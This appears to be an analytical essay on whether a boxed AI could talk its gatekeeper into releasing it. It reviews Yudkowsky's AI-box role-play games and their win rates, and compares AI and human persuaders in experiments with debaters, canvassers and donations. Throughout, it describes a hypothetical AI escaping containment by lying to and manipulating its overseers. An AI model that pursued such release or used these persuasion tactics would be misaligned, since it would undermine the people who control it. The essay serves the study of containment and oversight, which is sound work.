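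Governments already listen to people who know far more than they do. The critic who said the politician in the infrastructure story was merely deferring to a competent AI also compared AIs with human technical advisers. Such advisers often have aims of their own. They exaggerate the dangers in their field, for example, or let their politics affect their advice. They have a fair amount of influence, but ministers regularly overrule them, and democracies have survived relying on them.

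A minister can reject an epidemiologist's advice without winning an argument with her. He can say that schools matter too, or ask a second epidemiologist. Tom could likewise show the AI's reasons to someone who has never talked with it. This is probably the most realistic way for people to resist a cleverer speaker, since they don't have to be clever or especially stubborn to do it.

The critic meant the comparison only for systems short of superintelligence, and thought, with low confidence, that the politician's story was plausible for an AI that was superintelligent at persuasion or at making decisions. The comparison also fails if decision-makers can no longer follow the issues even with help from rival advisers. The story's author replied that an AI would be more like an adviser and a personal assistant combined, because it would also summarize the documents and conversations its user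 relies on. A boxed AI has that power only if its gatekeepers start asking it to summarize material for them.

We also judge an adviser's power across hundreds of decisions, so one who gets her way one time in twenty has very little. A boxed AI that succeeds just as rarely could still get out, because it needs to persuade someone to release it only once.

### Hard to move on average

Most of the evidence that people resist persuasion is about averages. Experiments often report the average shift in agreement, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group that nobody tried to persuade. Suppose an AI talks to a hundred people and the average shift is two points. Everyone may have moved by two points, in which case nobody is close to opening the box. But the average would be the same if ninety-eight people didn't move at all and two went from complete disagreement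 to complete agreement. The difference matters to a laboratory because either of those two might open the box. A large average shift can mislead in the other direction, because a third of the group may still be impossible to persuade.

People differ a lot in how easily they are persuaded. Cegłowski, who doubts that an AI could talk us into much, calls himself an incredibly persuadable person. In his twenties he used to listen to a late-night radio show about the paranormal while driving home through the forests of Vermont, and he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. The same person can also be vigilant about one thing and careless about another. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes believers who don't welcome dissenters and who seem to have traded their usual vigilance for something closer to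 recklessness. One possible reason it gives is that people don't always pay attention.

The theory of vigilance does not imply that anyone is impossible to persuade. Vigilant people accept good arguments from sources they trust, so vigilance alone would not make a gatekeeper refuse whatever he heard. He would also need something else, such as a settled policy of ignoring the AI's arguments.

Wiblin said that most people ignore dubious financial schemes they see online, but that the one in twenty who falls for them can get into a lot of trouble. If one gatekeeper in twenty would give way to the AI, and any of ten could open the box alone, the AI would have about a 40% chance of getting out. To bring this below 1%, each gatekeeper's chance of giving way would have to be less than about one in a thousand. Even if the laboratory tested 3,000 similar people and none gave way, it could be only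 about 95% confident that the true rate was that low, and only for persuaders no better than the one in the test.

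## What games between human players show

The closest thing to a test of this argument is the AI-box game, a role-play Yudkowsky started in 2002 in which one person plays the AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. Players have reported only a few dozen games since then, and none of the players was superintelligent. Even so, several gatekeepers who couldn't imagine losing released the AI.

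### How the game works

The AI player and the gatekeeper type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The AI player may lie, and may promise anything inside the story, but may not bribe or threaten the gatekeeper in real life. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. Yudkowsky explained that the AI player can continue past two hours for as long as the gatekeeper will listen. His second game lasted about four hours.

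A real gatekeeper would have some defences that a person playing the gatekeeper lacks. If they ask for a week to think it over, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. They also can't ask real friends for advice, or threaten to destroy the hardware the moment the AI argues for its freedom.

The AI player also decides the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs inside the story. *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a critical post on LessWrong, objects that this lets the AI player win in seconds, by announcing a text that forces the gatekeeper to open the box. One commenter replied that the AI can produce only what both players agree it could produce. The rules also let the gatekeeper settle any dispute, and being forced by an imaginary text isn't a voluntary decision to open the box. But players have taken the worry seriously. In a 2013 game, a gatekeeper called Alexei insisted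 on deciding the facts of the imaginary world himself.

Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after his second game. Until then the players had agreed only on the minimum length and on secrecy, though he says he followed the AI player's rules in both games.

Under the secrecy rule, the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky said that if people could read the transcripts, they would decide that those arguments wouldn't have worked on them. He has a point, because the AI player might have used different arguments on them. But the rule also stops anyone from checking whether the gatekeeper seriously tried to resist.

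### Who won

Yudkowsky beat Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. He would have owed them $10 and $20 if they had held out. *Shut up and do the impossible!*, his 2008 essay on attempting things that look hopeless, describes three later games for much more money. The gatekeepers in those games offered to pay him, with talk of $5,000, if he could persuade them to let him out. He won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped playing because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

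Tuxedage, a LessWrong user, lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. In September, Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported a win against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, as well as a game that he had won as gatekeeper. SoundLogic later decided, after a fair bit of thought, that releasing the AI had been a mistake. (In a real laboratory that would have been too late.)

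Tuxedage lost two more games that month. His opponents each paid $300 to play, with $750 at stake if he won. Alexei held out for two and a half hours, and an anonymous gatekeeper for five. Tuxedage later won another game and gave his record as three wins and three losses. That record seems to include the game he won as gatekeeper, so he probably won two games and lost three as the AI.

Justin Corwin played the longest series, with 26 games as the AI. According to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, he won "many - but not all" of them. His games had no time limit, and he approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him. The lack of an exact count of his wins makes the series less useful as evidence.

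*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024) describes a more recent loss by Datawitch, a software engineer who had been sure of winning. The game lasted about four hours, with no money at stake. The players lived together, so the AI player already knew the gatekeeper well. *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection* describes another game without money, played in front of a witness, in which the gatekeeper held out and the AI player eventually gave up.

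Tuxedage thought that the AI player usually loses. In 2013, he knew of only one win besides his own and Yudkowsky's. Corwin's games suggest that wins are more common than Tuxedage thought, if the forum's "many" is accurate.

### How little five games can tell us

Yudkowsky won three games out of five, or 60%. The exact 95% confidence interval for his underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 95%, so the results fit a player who normally wins one game in five or one who normally wins nine in ten. Adding Tuxedage's games gives five wins in ten, with an interval from 19% to 81%, but we have heard of these two players partly because they won.

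Some games go unreported. One commenter on Datawitch's post, who had "predictably" won as gatekeeper, wondered whether gatekeepers bother to report such wins. Another mentioned an easy win as gatekeeper in about 2015. There are probably more unreported wins like these, because a story about somebody typing "no" for two hours isn't very interesting.

Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games and lost two of the three high-stakes ones. This is only weak evidence that the money mattered, because if the stakes made no difference, both losses would still fall among the high-stakes games 30% of the time. *AI-box experiment*, an article on a sceptical wiki, says instead that he beat his own followers and lost to outsiders, but it doesn't explain how it sorted the players into those groups. It quotes Russell Wallace, one of the two gatekeepers who held out, as saying that he considered the question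 seriously but "at no point was I on the verge" of releasing the AI.

Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing and couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them to let it out. He dropped this policy for the expensive games, whose gatekeepers seemed to him merely curious. They did better than the two gatekeepers who firmly believed in boxing, which may or may not be luck.

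### Whether the gatekeepers were really trying

Most gatekeepers volunteered, many through a forum where people worry about AI, and some paid to play. One commenter under Datawitch's post suspects gatekeepers give in because they don't much care about winning, or because they want other people to take AI safety seriously. Tuxedage wondered whether his opponents had praised his play partly to justify what they had spent.

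These players might represent the people who would guard a real box, though they don't represent the general public. A laboratory would probably recruit gatekeepers who know a lot about AI and enjoy an argument. But it could at least avoid hiring anyone who wanted to prove that boxes don't work.

A more serious problem is that the players all know the release is fictional. In a 2002 exchange with Yudkowsky, Finney asked what the gatekeepers thought would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. A player who opens an imaginary box loses $10 and perhaps some pride, while Tom might kill everyone he knows by opening a real one.

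But the reward is fictional too. If the AI player announces a cure for cancer, the cure works under the rules of the game, but it won't help a player's real sister. The game removes Tom's strongest reason for opening the box as well as his strongest reason for keeping it shut. We don't know which would matter more to him, so we can't say whether real stakes would make release more or less likely.

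Games with larger stakes would at least show whether gatekeepers were trying. Under Datawitch's post, a commenter offered to play gatekeeper and bet between $10,000 and $100,000 against a tenth as much, and predicted that nobody would accept. A second commenter offered similar odds. An AI player would profit on average if their chance of winning were above one in eleven, or about 9%. People can have good reasons to turn down a large bet, but a win on those terms would be much more impressive than a win for $20.

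Another commenter there pointed out that prisoners and their guards play something like this game all the time, and that the prisoners nearly always lose. A hospital worker replied with several escapes, including one by a patient who slipped away from his escort. Slipping away isn't persuasion, so the reply doesn't support the argument that an AI could talk its way out. The comparison with prisons is still imperfect, because guards work in teams under supervision, while the gatekeeper in the game decides alone. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee but said he didn't have time to run them.

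### What secrecy hides

*About the AI-Box experiment* objects that a win shows only that somebody agreed to post a message saying the AI got out. The person playing the AI might have threatened the gatekeeper's family, which a boxed AI couldn't do. The rules forbid this, and *Shut up and do the impossible!* says there was no bribe or clever trick, but outsiders have to take the players' word for it. One commenter under the critical post noted that even a published transcript could be forged.

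Fraud is probably not the main worry, because several unconnected people have reported losing as gatekeeper, and some of them were plainly embarrassed by it. A transcript would be less useful for ruling out fraud than for showing whether the gatekeeper fought hard, gave in out of boredom, or lost to an argument that only works in a game.

A game can be checked without publishing its full transcript. Alexei read the transcript of the anonymous gatekeeper's game and confirmed that both players had followed the rules, though he wasn't quite neutral, because he had just played Tuxedage and been impressed. A commenter under *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* proposed that a trusted reader publicly answer a few set questions, such as whether there was a real-world bribe and whether the gatekeeper let the AI out to publicize AI safety.

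One of the players in that game defended the secrecy, saying the conversation contained things they wouldn't want on the internet and would have gone differently without privacy. Another commenter added that a gatekeeper with an audience would have a huge incentive not to be the sucker who let the AI out. That is probably true, but it is a strange defence of the game. A real gatekeeper like Tom would have the same incentive, because his employer would presumably record every word.

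### What a single win can refute

When a sceptic on the mailing list asked what such a game could prove, Yudkowsky answered that people kept telling him they couldn't imagine anything that would persuade them against their will, and that he wanted to show them they were wrong. He never offered the game as a measure of how often a boxed AI would get out, and his page calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

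One honest win is enough to show that feeling certain is a poor guide, though it can't prove that the next person who says "no one could talk me into it" is wrong. If gatekeepers who saw "no chance" of losing really each had a 1% chance of losing, Yudkowsky would have had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning three or more games out of five. Either those gatekeepers were badly overconfident or they weren't really trying.

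Some confident gatekeepers were right. Before their games, Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning and the anonymous gatekeeper gave him less than 1%, and both gatekeepers won. Tuxedage had put his own chances at 90% and 85%. If those estimates had been accurate, he would have had only a 1.5% chance of losing both games.

Holding out made both gatekeepers less confident. The anonymous one had given a superintelligence a 50% chance of persuading him, and raised this to more than 80% after winning. Both said they had come close to losing. We can't check that without the transcripts, but a near miss would be a sensible reason to lose confidence.

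Proponents can also say, as Datawitch does in the comments, that the AI player is badly handicapped. The gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours, rather than every working day for years. The AI player can't escape through a flaw in the software, and is only a person, who has to type at human speed and think of replies while the gatekeeper waits. Datawitch therefore calls the occasional wins weak evidence that a superintelligence could get out, which seems right. The wins support Finney's argument for the weak claim, but they don't show how much better a superintelligence would be, or whether it would succeed with the gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage.

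The handicap also makes the game a one-sided test, because proponents can count every win as support for their argument and blame every loss on the player being human. Yudkowsky could explain his two losses this way without changing his mind.

### How far to change one's mind

Bayes's rule gives a rough idea of how much the games should affect belief in the middle claim, the one that matters most to a laboratory. Suppose someone starts out 50% sure that it is true. If it is true, occasional wins by human players are very likely, say 90%, because people who would give way to a superintelligence would probably sometimes give way to a clever human. If it is false, occasional wins are still fairly likely, say 70%. Players might open an imaginary box out of curiosity, even though they would never open a real one. The new degree of belief is

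(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%.

So the games should move this person's estimate by about six points. The result depends most on the 70%, which is only a guess. Someone who thinks the gatekeepers took their job seriously, so that wins would be surprising if the middle claim were false, might put it at 30% and should end up at 75%. Much of the argument about secrecy and small stakes is about this number.

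The games aren't independent evidence, so applying the rule again for each win would be a mistake. Five separate updates of the same size would take the 50% to about 78%. But if players open imaginary boxes too easily, that explains the fifth win as well as the first.

### What a better experiment would need

Finney suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer reasons for keeping the AI in the box. Readers could then see how committed the gatekeeper was at the start. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it the next time he played.

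The experimenters would also have to announce every game beforehand and report every result, so that dull wins for the gatekeeper weren't left out. They should recruit the gatekeepers themselves, preferably from people who might do the job in a real laboratory, and give them a strong reason to refuse. For example, each gatekeeper could control $1,000 for a charity of their choice, which the charity would lose if the AI got out, so that releasing it would do some real harm. Independent readers could check the transcripts.

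Experiments with real AI persuaders already use some of the controls a box experiment would need. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned people to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about a neutral subject. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A box experiment would also need a neutral-chat group, because some gatekeepers might open the box after two hours of pleasant conversation about an unrelated subject.

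It would also need many more games. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred games, several times as many as Corwin played. Each game takes at least two hours and requires a skilled persuader.

The AI player's freedom would be the hardest thing to reproduce in a rigorous experiment. The rules release that player from all the ethical limits on ordinary persuasion, which is reasonable if the point is to imitate a hostile superintelligence. Tuxedage said that some of the tactics he invented disgusted him, and that he wasn't himself for days after losing to Alexei. A university ethics committee would be unlikely to approve of this, so the experiment would probably have to use gentler methods than the amateurs did. If every gatekeeper then held out, proponents could fairly say that a hostile AI wouldn't limit itself to those methods.

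## How AI compares with the best human persuaders

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers have found that today's AI is more persuasive than skilled humans, by a clear margin, in typed conversations about politics and charity. This is good evidence that a superintelligence would be more persuasive than humans, but much weaker evidence that anyone would let it out of a box.

### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

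The most thorough comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a set of four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. All changes in rating are relative to a control group that had only a neutral chat with an AI. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to give plenty of information.

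To find strong human persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament for 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them vote on which policies to argue, and paid them for about eight hours of research. Finally, they hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each group could win £1,000.

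| Human persuaders | Number of people | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them the AI's instructions, how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, the debaters made about 50% more factual claims, but they moved listeners only one point further than before, which could easily be chance. The AI still moved listeners 4.1 points further than they did.

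Even the best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated shift of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Most people held only about 8 to 25 conversations, so the statistical method pulled each person's estimate towards their group's average, which could hide an exceptionally persuasive person. Without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, while chance alone would produce about sixteen if every human were exactly as good as the AI.

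The comparison is limited because the persuaders and listeners were strangers. People may well listen more to someone they know and trust. In a laboratory, the gatekeeper's colleagues would have that advantage, and they presumably want the AI to stay boxed. But after a year of daily conversation with the gatekeeper, the AI might have it too.

### True claims and false ones

The AI seems to have won by quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made some 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and when the researchers held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across thirteen human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. (Group averages line up much more neatly than individual conversations do, so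 this doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why one person changes their mind.)

Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether a listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is some evidence against the theory of epistemic vigilance, but these listeners had little reason to check, since being wrong about housing policy had no consequences for them. A gatekeeper could pause the conversation to look things up.

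Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive, though. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports a test in which a model was told to make facts up. The model made slightly more false claims than it did without that instruction, but it was no more persuasive.

### Giving away part of a pound

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* involved money, because changing an opinion about a policy costs nothing. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave larger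 amounts.

These figures come from the revised paper, in which the AI's lead is 14.7 points. Clark (2026) reports a lead of 10.8 points in *Import AI 462*, based on an earlier version of the paper.

The professional canvassers lost badly to the AI in text. They usually work face to face, so typing may have made them less persuasive, but text is the relevant comparison because a boxed AI would normally be restricted to it. A bigger limitation is that the listeners sacrificed so little. They gave away part of a pound that they had received within the past hour, to a charity that few people dislike.

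### What is left after some months

In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers asked the listeners the same questions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The charity listeners received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they did with it.

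This fits the view in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper on AI and public opinion, that it will remain difficult to make a lasting change in what large numbers of people think. But a boxed AI would only need to persuade its gatekeeper for long enough to be released, so it wouldn't matter if he later returned to his old opinion.

Because the effect of persuasion fades, a laboratory would benefit from making gatekeepers wait before acting. It isn't clear how long they would have to wait, because *Levers* found that about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The laboratory would also have to prevent further conversation during the wait, or the AI could persuade them again.

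### Why other studies found a tie

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. The estimated difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval of about -0.05 to 0.09.

The choice of studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled explains most of the contradiction. Their search ended in May 2025, before any of the experiments with debaters and canvassers. Of the twelve comparisons they used, five tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then, and seven tested a single written message, which gives the AI no chance to answer objections or present a large number of facts. When they considered several factors together, AI did better against humans in conversation than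 in one-off messages. They warn that this result is fragile, because an analysis with five variables and only twelve data points can easily find patterns that aren't there.

The choice of model matters as well. In an experiment that the meta-analysis included, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, 2025) paid people to answer ten two-choice quiz questions correctly while a persuader tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers went along with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time. In a follow-up, the figure for DeepSeek v3 was 62.6%, against 59.3% for humans on the same kinds of question, a difference that could be due to chance.

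Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, showed 835 people short texts on ten political questions. Texts by GPT-4 changed their views no more than neutral texts did, even though the researchers had tailored them to each reader. A much smaller model became more persuasive after extra training on persuasive arguments. Each group had only about 170 people, so the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. Still, the result suggests that a capable model may persuade nobody if the format is poor and no one has trained it to persuade.

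The finding that AI and human persuaders tie applies mainly to older models and short messages. It is weak evidence about a boxed AI, which would be newer and could hold a conversation.

### Whether bigger models persuade better

*Levers* is the largest study of how much more persuasive than expert humans AI could become. In the study, 19 models talked with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The largest model was trained with more than ten thousand times as much computation as the smallest. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion, so a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the largest ones tested should gain about 3.2 points.

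This is slow. At that rate, another 30 points would take about nineteen tenfold increases, which nobody will ever be able to build.

Training methods made more difference than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, equal in size and released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. Among the models that companies had trained for conversation themselves, scale was not reliably linked to persuasiveness, probably because each company had trained its models differently.

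Proponents expect a superintelligence to search for persuasive replies by testing them on a simulated listener, and one of the training methods in *Levers* is a crude version of that search. A second model, trained to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind, chose from at least a dozen candidates at every turn. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a far larger commercial one. The companies' own models gained only about 0.6 points on average, because their candidate replies tended to be fairly similar. A superintelligence could presumably think of more varied replies and predict their effects more accurately, but so far the search has brought only modest gains.

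The researchers also estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training they had tested would produce an average shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

The persuasiveness of single messages improves even less with model size. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 short messages and showed them to some of the 25,982 Americans in the study. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models less than a tenth of their size, and none was significantly more persuasive than messages the researchers wrote. Persuasiveness depended on whether a message made sense, stayed on the subject and argued for the assigned side. The largest models already did all three perfectly, so they had no room to improve on them.

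Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results, which implies a gain of about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in model size. But the results include tiny models that often failed to write a usable message, and those models gain the most from being made larger. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, the best-fitting curve in the published version predicts a gain of less than one point from making the largest models ten times bigger.

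Critics of the box argument can fairly cite these results against anyone who expects persuasiveness to rise steeply as models grow. The results are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would not just be a larger copy of GPT-4o and might persuade people in ways that no current model uses. The trend shows that scaling is a slow way to make models much more persuasive, but it does not rule out other ways.

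### How much depends on skill

Human persuaders within a group, such as the tournament winners, were surprisingly similar in ability. The standard deviation of their true abilities was about 0.7 points, so a persuader better than 99% of the group would move listeners only about 1.6 points more than the average member. Skill mattered somewhat between groups, since the debaters moved people 3.6 points further than ordinary online workers did.

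The topic seems to matter more than the writer. Both people and AI find it easier to change someone's mind about healthcare for veterans than about affirmative action. The AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points, depending on the policy. In the study of single messages, the standard deviation of the persuasive effect was 2.3 points across issues but only 1.0 across models of similar size.

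Listeners differ a lot too. In the quiz experiment, some people followed Claude's advice on every question, while at least one followed it on only one question in ten. Some of this variation is luck, because each person got only a few questions, but the range is much wider than the one among persuaders.

This mostly favors a laboratory, because it chooses the listener and knows the topic in advance. It can pick people who are hard to persuade and prepare them for the AI's request to be let out, so a more persuasive AI may gain little against them.

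In the single-message study, however, the effect varied most from one message to another, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Some of this variation came from weak models that wandered off the subject. But if most of it reflects real differences between arguments, an AI that could pick the best of a hundred arguments would gain up to about eight points over an average argument. Human persuaders may be alike because none of them can predict which of their arguments will work. Proponents expect a superintelligence to have this ability.

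### How Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction stands

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. This is one of several predictions they meant to help show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

*ai is not normal technology* (2026), a forum essay, says that events are already proving this prediction wrong. Its main evidence is an experiment in which GPT-4, given some personal information about its opponents, usually did better than humans in one-to-one debates. But the prediction was about trained humans, and those in the experiment were ordinary online workers. The essay also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. These deaths are terrible, but they aren't evidence of how chatbots compare with trained humans.

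The donation experiment is a much better test. The canvassers were professionals, the money was real, and giving it away was, in a narrow sense, against the listener's interest. The AI had more than three times their effect. So the prediction has failed for small sacrifices, but it hasn't been tested for large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that they meant a larger sacrifice than giving 21 pence to a children's charity, but then they need to say how large.

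### From changing an opinion to opening a box

These experiments support the weak claim better than the AI-box games did. Current AI out-persuades world-champion debaters in text, and a superintelligence would presumably be at least as persuasive. But the doubt about experienced salespeople and politicians remains.

The middle claim requires more than this, because at least one person must go from refusing to acting. The closest figure we have is the share of opponents who changed sides. Among listeners who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Some of those listeners presumably started near the middle of the scale and had only a few points to move. Unlike gatekeepers, none of them had orders to hold their position or a job that depended on it.

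Tom would also know more about his subject than most listeners knew about theirs. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. That difference is real, but Tom couldn't rely on it to protect him. In the research so far, labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive, so knowing that he is talking to an AI may not protect him either.

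A bigger problem for proponents is that people's opinions can change without their actions changing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated. Fact-filled conversations, which work best for changing opinions, worked less well at getting people to take political action. So we can't infer from a 13-point shift on a policy question how likely Tom is to open the box.

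The quiz is closer to Tom's situation in one way, because the listeners lost money if they were misled and knew their partner's input might not be helpful. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, 45.7% chose it, compared with 35.4% when a human did. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% wrong, so Claude's deception changed roughly 15 answers in a hundred.

Claude's lead over human persuaders also started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each one after that. When quiz takers rejected a wrong answer that Claude argued for and stayed confident in the right one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. Liu and colleagues think people learned to discount the AI once they had seen it argue for something false.

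That is encouraging for a laboratory, but the rules required Claude to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, even when the listener clearly knew it was wrong. A boxed AI, like the one in the story of the politician, could choose when to try to persuade someone.

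## Whether a text channel limits persuasion

AI outperformed the debaters and canvassers in typed conversation, so a text channel doesn't prevent persuasion. But text removes the voice, face and physical presence that human persuaders rely on, and the laboratory can also limit the length and frequency of the AI's messages. Critics conclude that even if some way of persuading Tom exists, the AI may not be able to use it through such a restricted channel.

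The objection that a text channel limits persuasion often treats three different limits as one. Restricting the AI to text limits the kinds of cue it can use, by excluding tone of voice, for example. A cap on the length or speed of its messages limits how much it can say, and a cap on its hours limits how long it can spend with each gatekeeper. A channel can have some of these limits without the others. A love letter has no voice but may run to ten pages. A husband's text messages may be only five words long, but after twenty years together his wife acts on them without question.

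### Voice, face and standing

Asking in person works far better than asking by email. Western News (2017) describes an experiment in which 45 people used the same script to ask 450 strangers to fill in a short survey. Asking face to face was 34 times as effective as emailing. Only about 3 in 100 of the emailed strangers agreed, although the senders had expected more than half to. *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email* (Reynolds, 2022) describes another experiment, in which people asked friends to proofread half a page. Asking in person worked better than even a video call. One possible reason is that it's awkward to refuse somebody who is looking at you.

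Releasing the AI is also an action, so these results are more relevant than studies of opinion. But people can easily ignore an email, whereas Tom's job is to read what the AI writes and reply. An article on a London School of Economics blog reports a study in which about 85% of people made a promise when asked face to face, by phone or in a live typed chat, compared with about 60% when asked by email. This suggests that much of email's weakness comes from the delay, which wouldn't affect a boxed AI that answers at once.

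Speech still has some advantage over live typing. In *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026) paired people who disagreed about issues such as drug legalization and had them either talk or type. Those who talked moved further towards their partner's position, though only by about 0.15 standard deviations. They used about three times as many words as those who typed, but the extra words didn't explain the benefits of talking. Adding video didn't help.

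Some of this advantage could survive in a text channel, because people choose different words when they talk, and an AI could deliberately write that way. When people talk, they agree more often, express less negative emotion and more often present a claim as their own view. Bevis and colleagues asked outsiders to judge how well the partners had understood each other. Outsiders who only read the conversations still rated the spoken ones higher than the typed ones, by about 60% as much as outsiders who listened.

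*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) provides the clearest case of a voice and a face helping an AI persuade people. In the study, 576 Americans chose between pairs of household products, where one product in each pair had less packaging. Most then talked with an AI and chose again. Those who spoke with an animated character (a beluga whale, a simulated celebrity or an ordinary woman) picked 0.4 to 0.6 more of the greener products, out of four, than those who typed to a chatbot.

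That is a large effect for a task with only four choices, but nobody actually bought anything. The ordinary woman was no better than the chatbot at changing environmental attitudes, and none of the AIs made people significantly more willing to donate. The text chatbot had no effect on product choice, which is odd because text has worked well elsewhere. A likely reason is that the researchers had every AI hold back most figures unless someone asked for them, so the chatbot couldn't give people as many facts as the AI that beat the debaters did.

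Other comparisons found smaller differences or none. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues) found that political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text. In *Future You* (2025), people talked with an AI simulation of their older selves, and the text, voice and avatar versions had equivalent psychological effects. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI could persuade people in both text and audio, but its groups of 32 and 24 people were too small to detect a modest difference between the two.

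Text may even work better than speech when an AI wants people to confide in it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people who typed to a chatbot showed more emotion and revealed more about themselves than people who spoke to one. A gatekeeper could easily end up typing about something as private as his sister's cancer.

Appearing authoritative doesn't seem to make an AI much more persuasive. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an AI reduced 955 people's confidence in conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs. It did about equally well whether the researchers described it as an AI or as a human expert. Moore and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs slightly less when the AI appealed more to authority. So an AI may not lose much persuasive power by lacking visible signs of authority,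 at least when it is arguing about facts.

### How much the AI can write

How much an AI says may matter more than whether it has a face. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared text chatbots with a campaign video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The chatbots raised the share of people who agreed by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the video. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote around 600 words and could answer objections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a face and voice.

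*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested quantity more directly by limiting the AI to a debater's pace, about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of its usual 294 words almost at once. This eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations had about as many turns as before, so people leaving early doesn't explain the drop.

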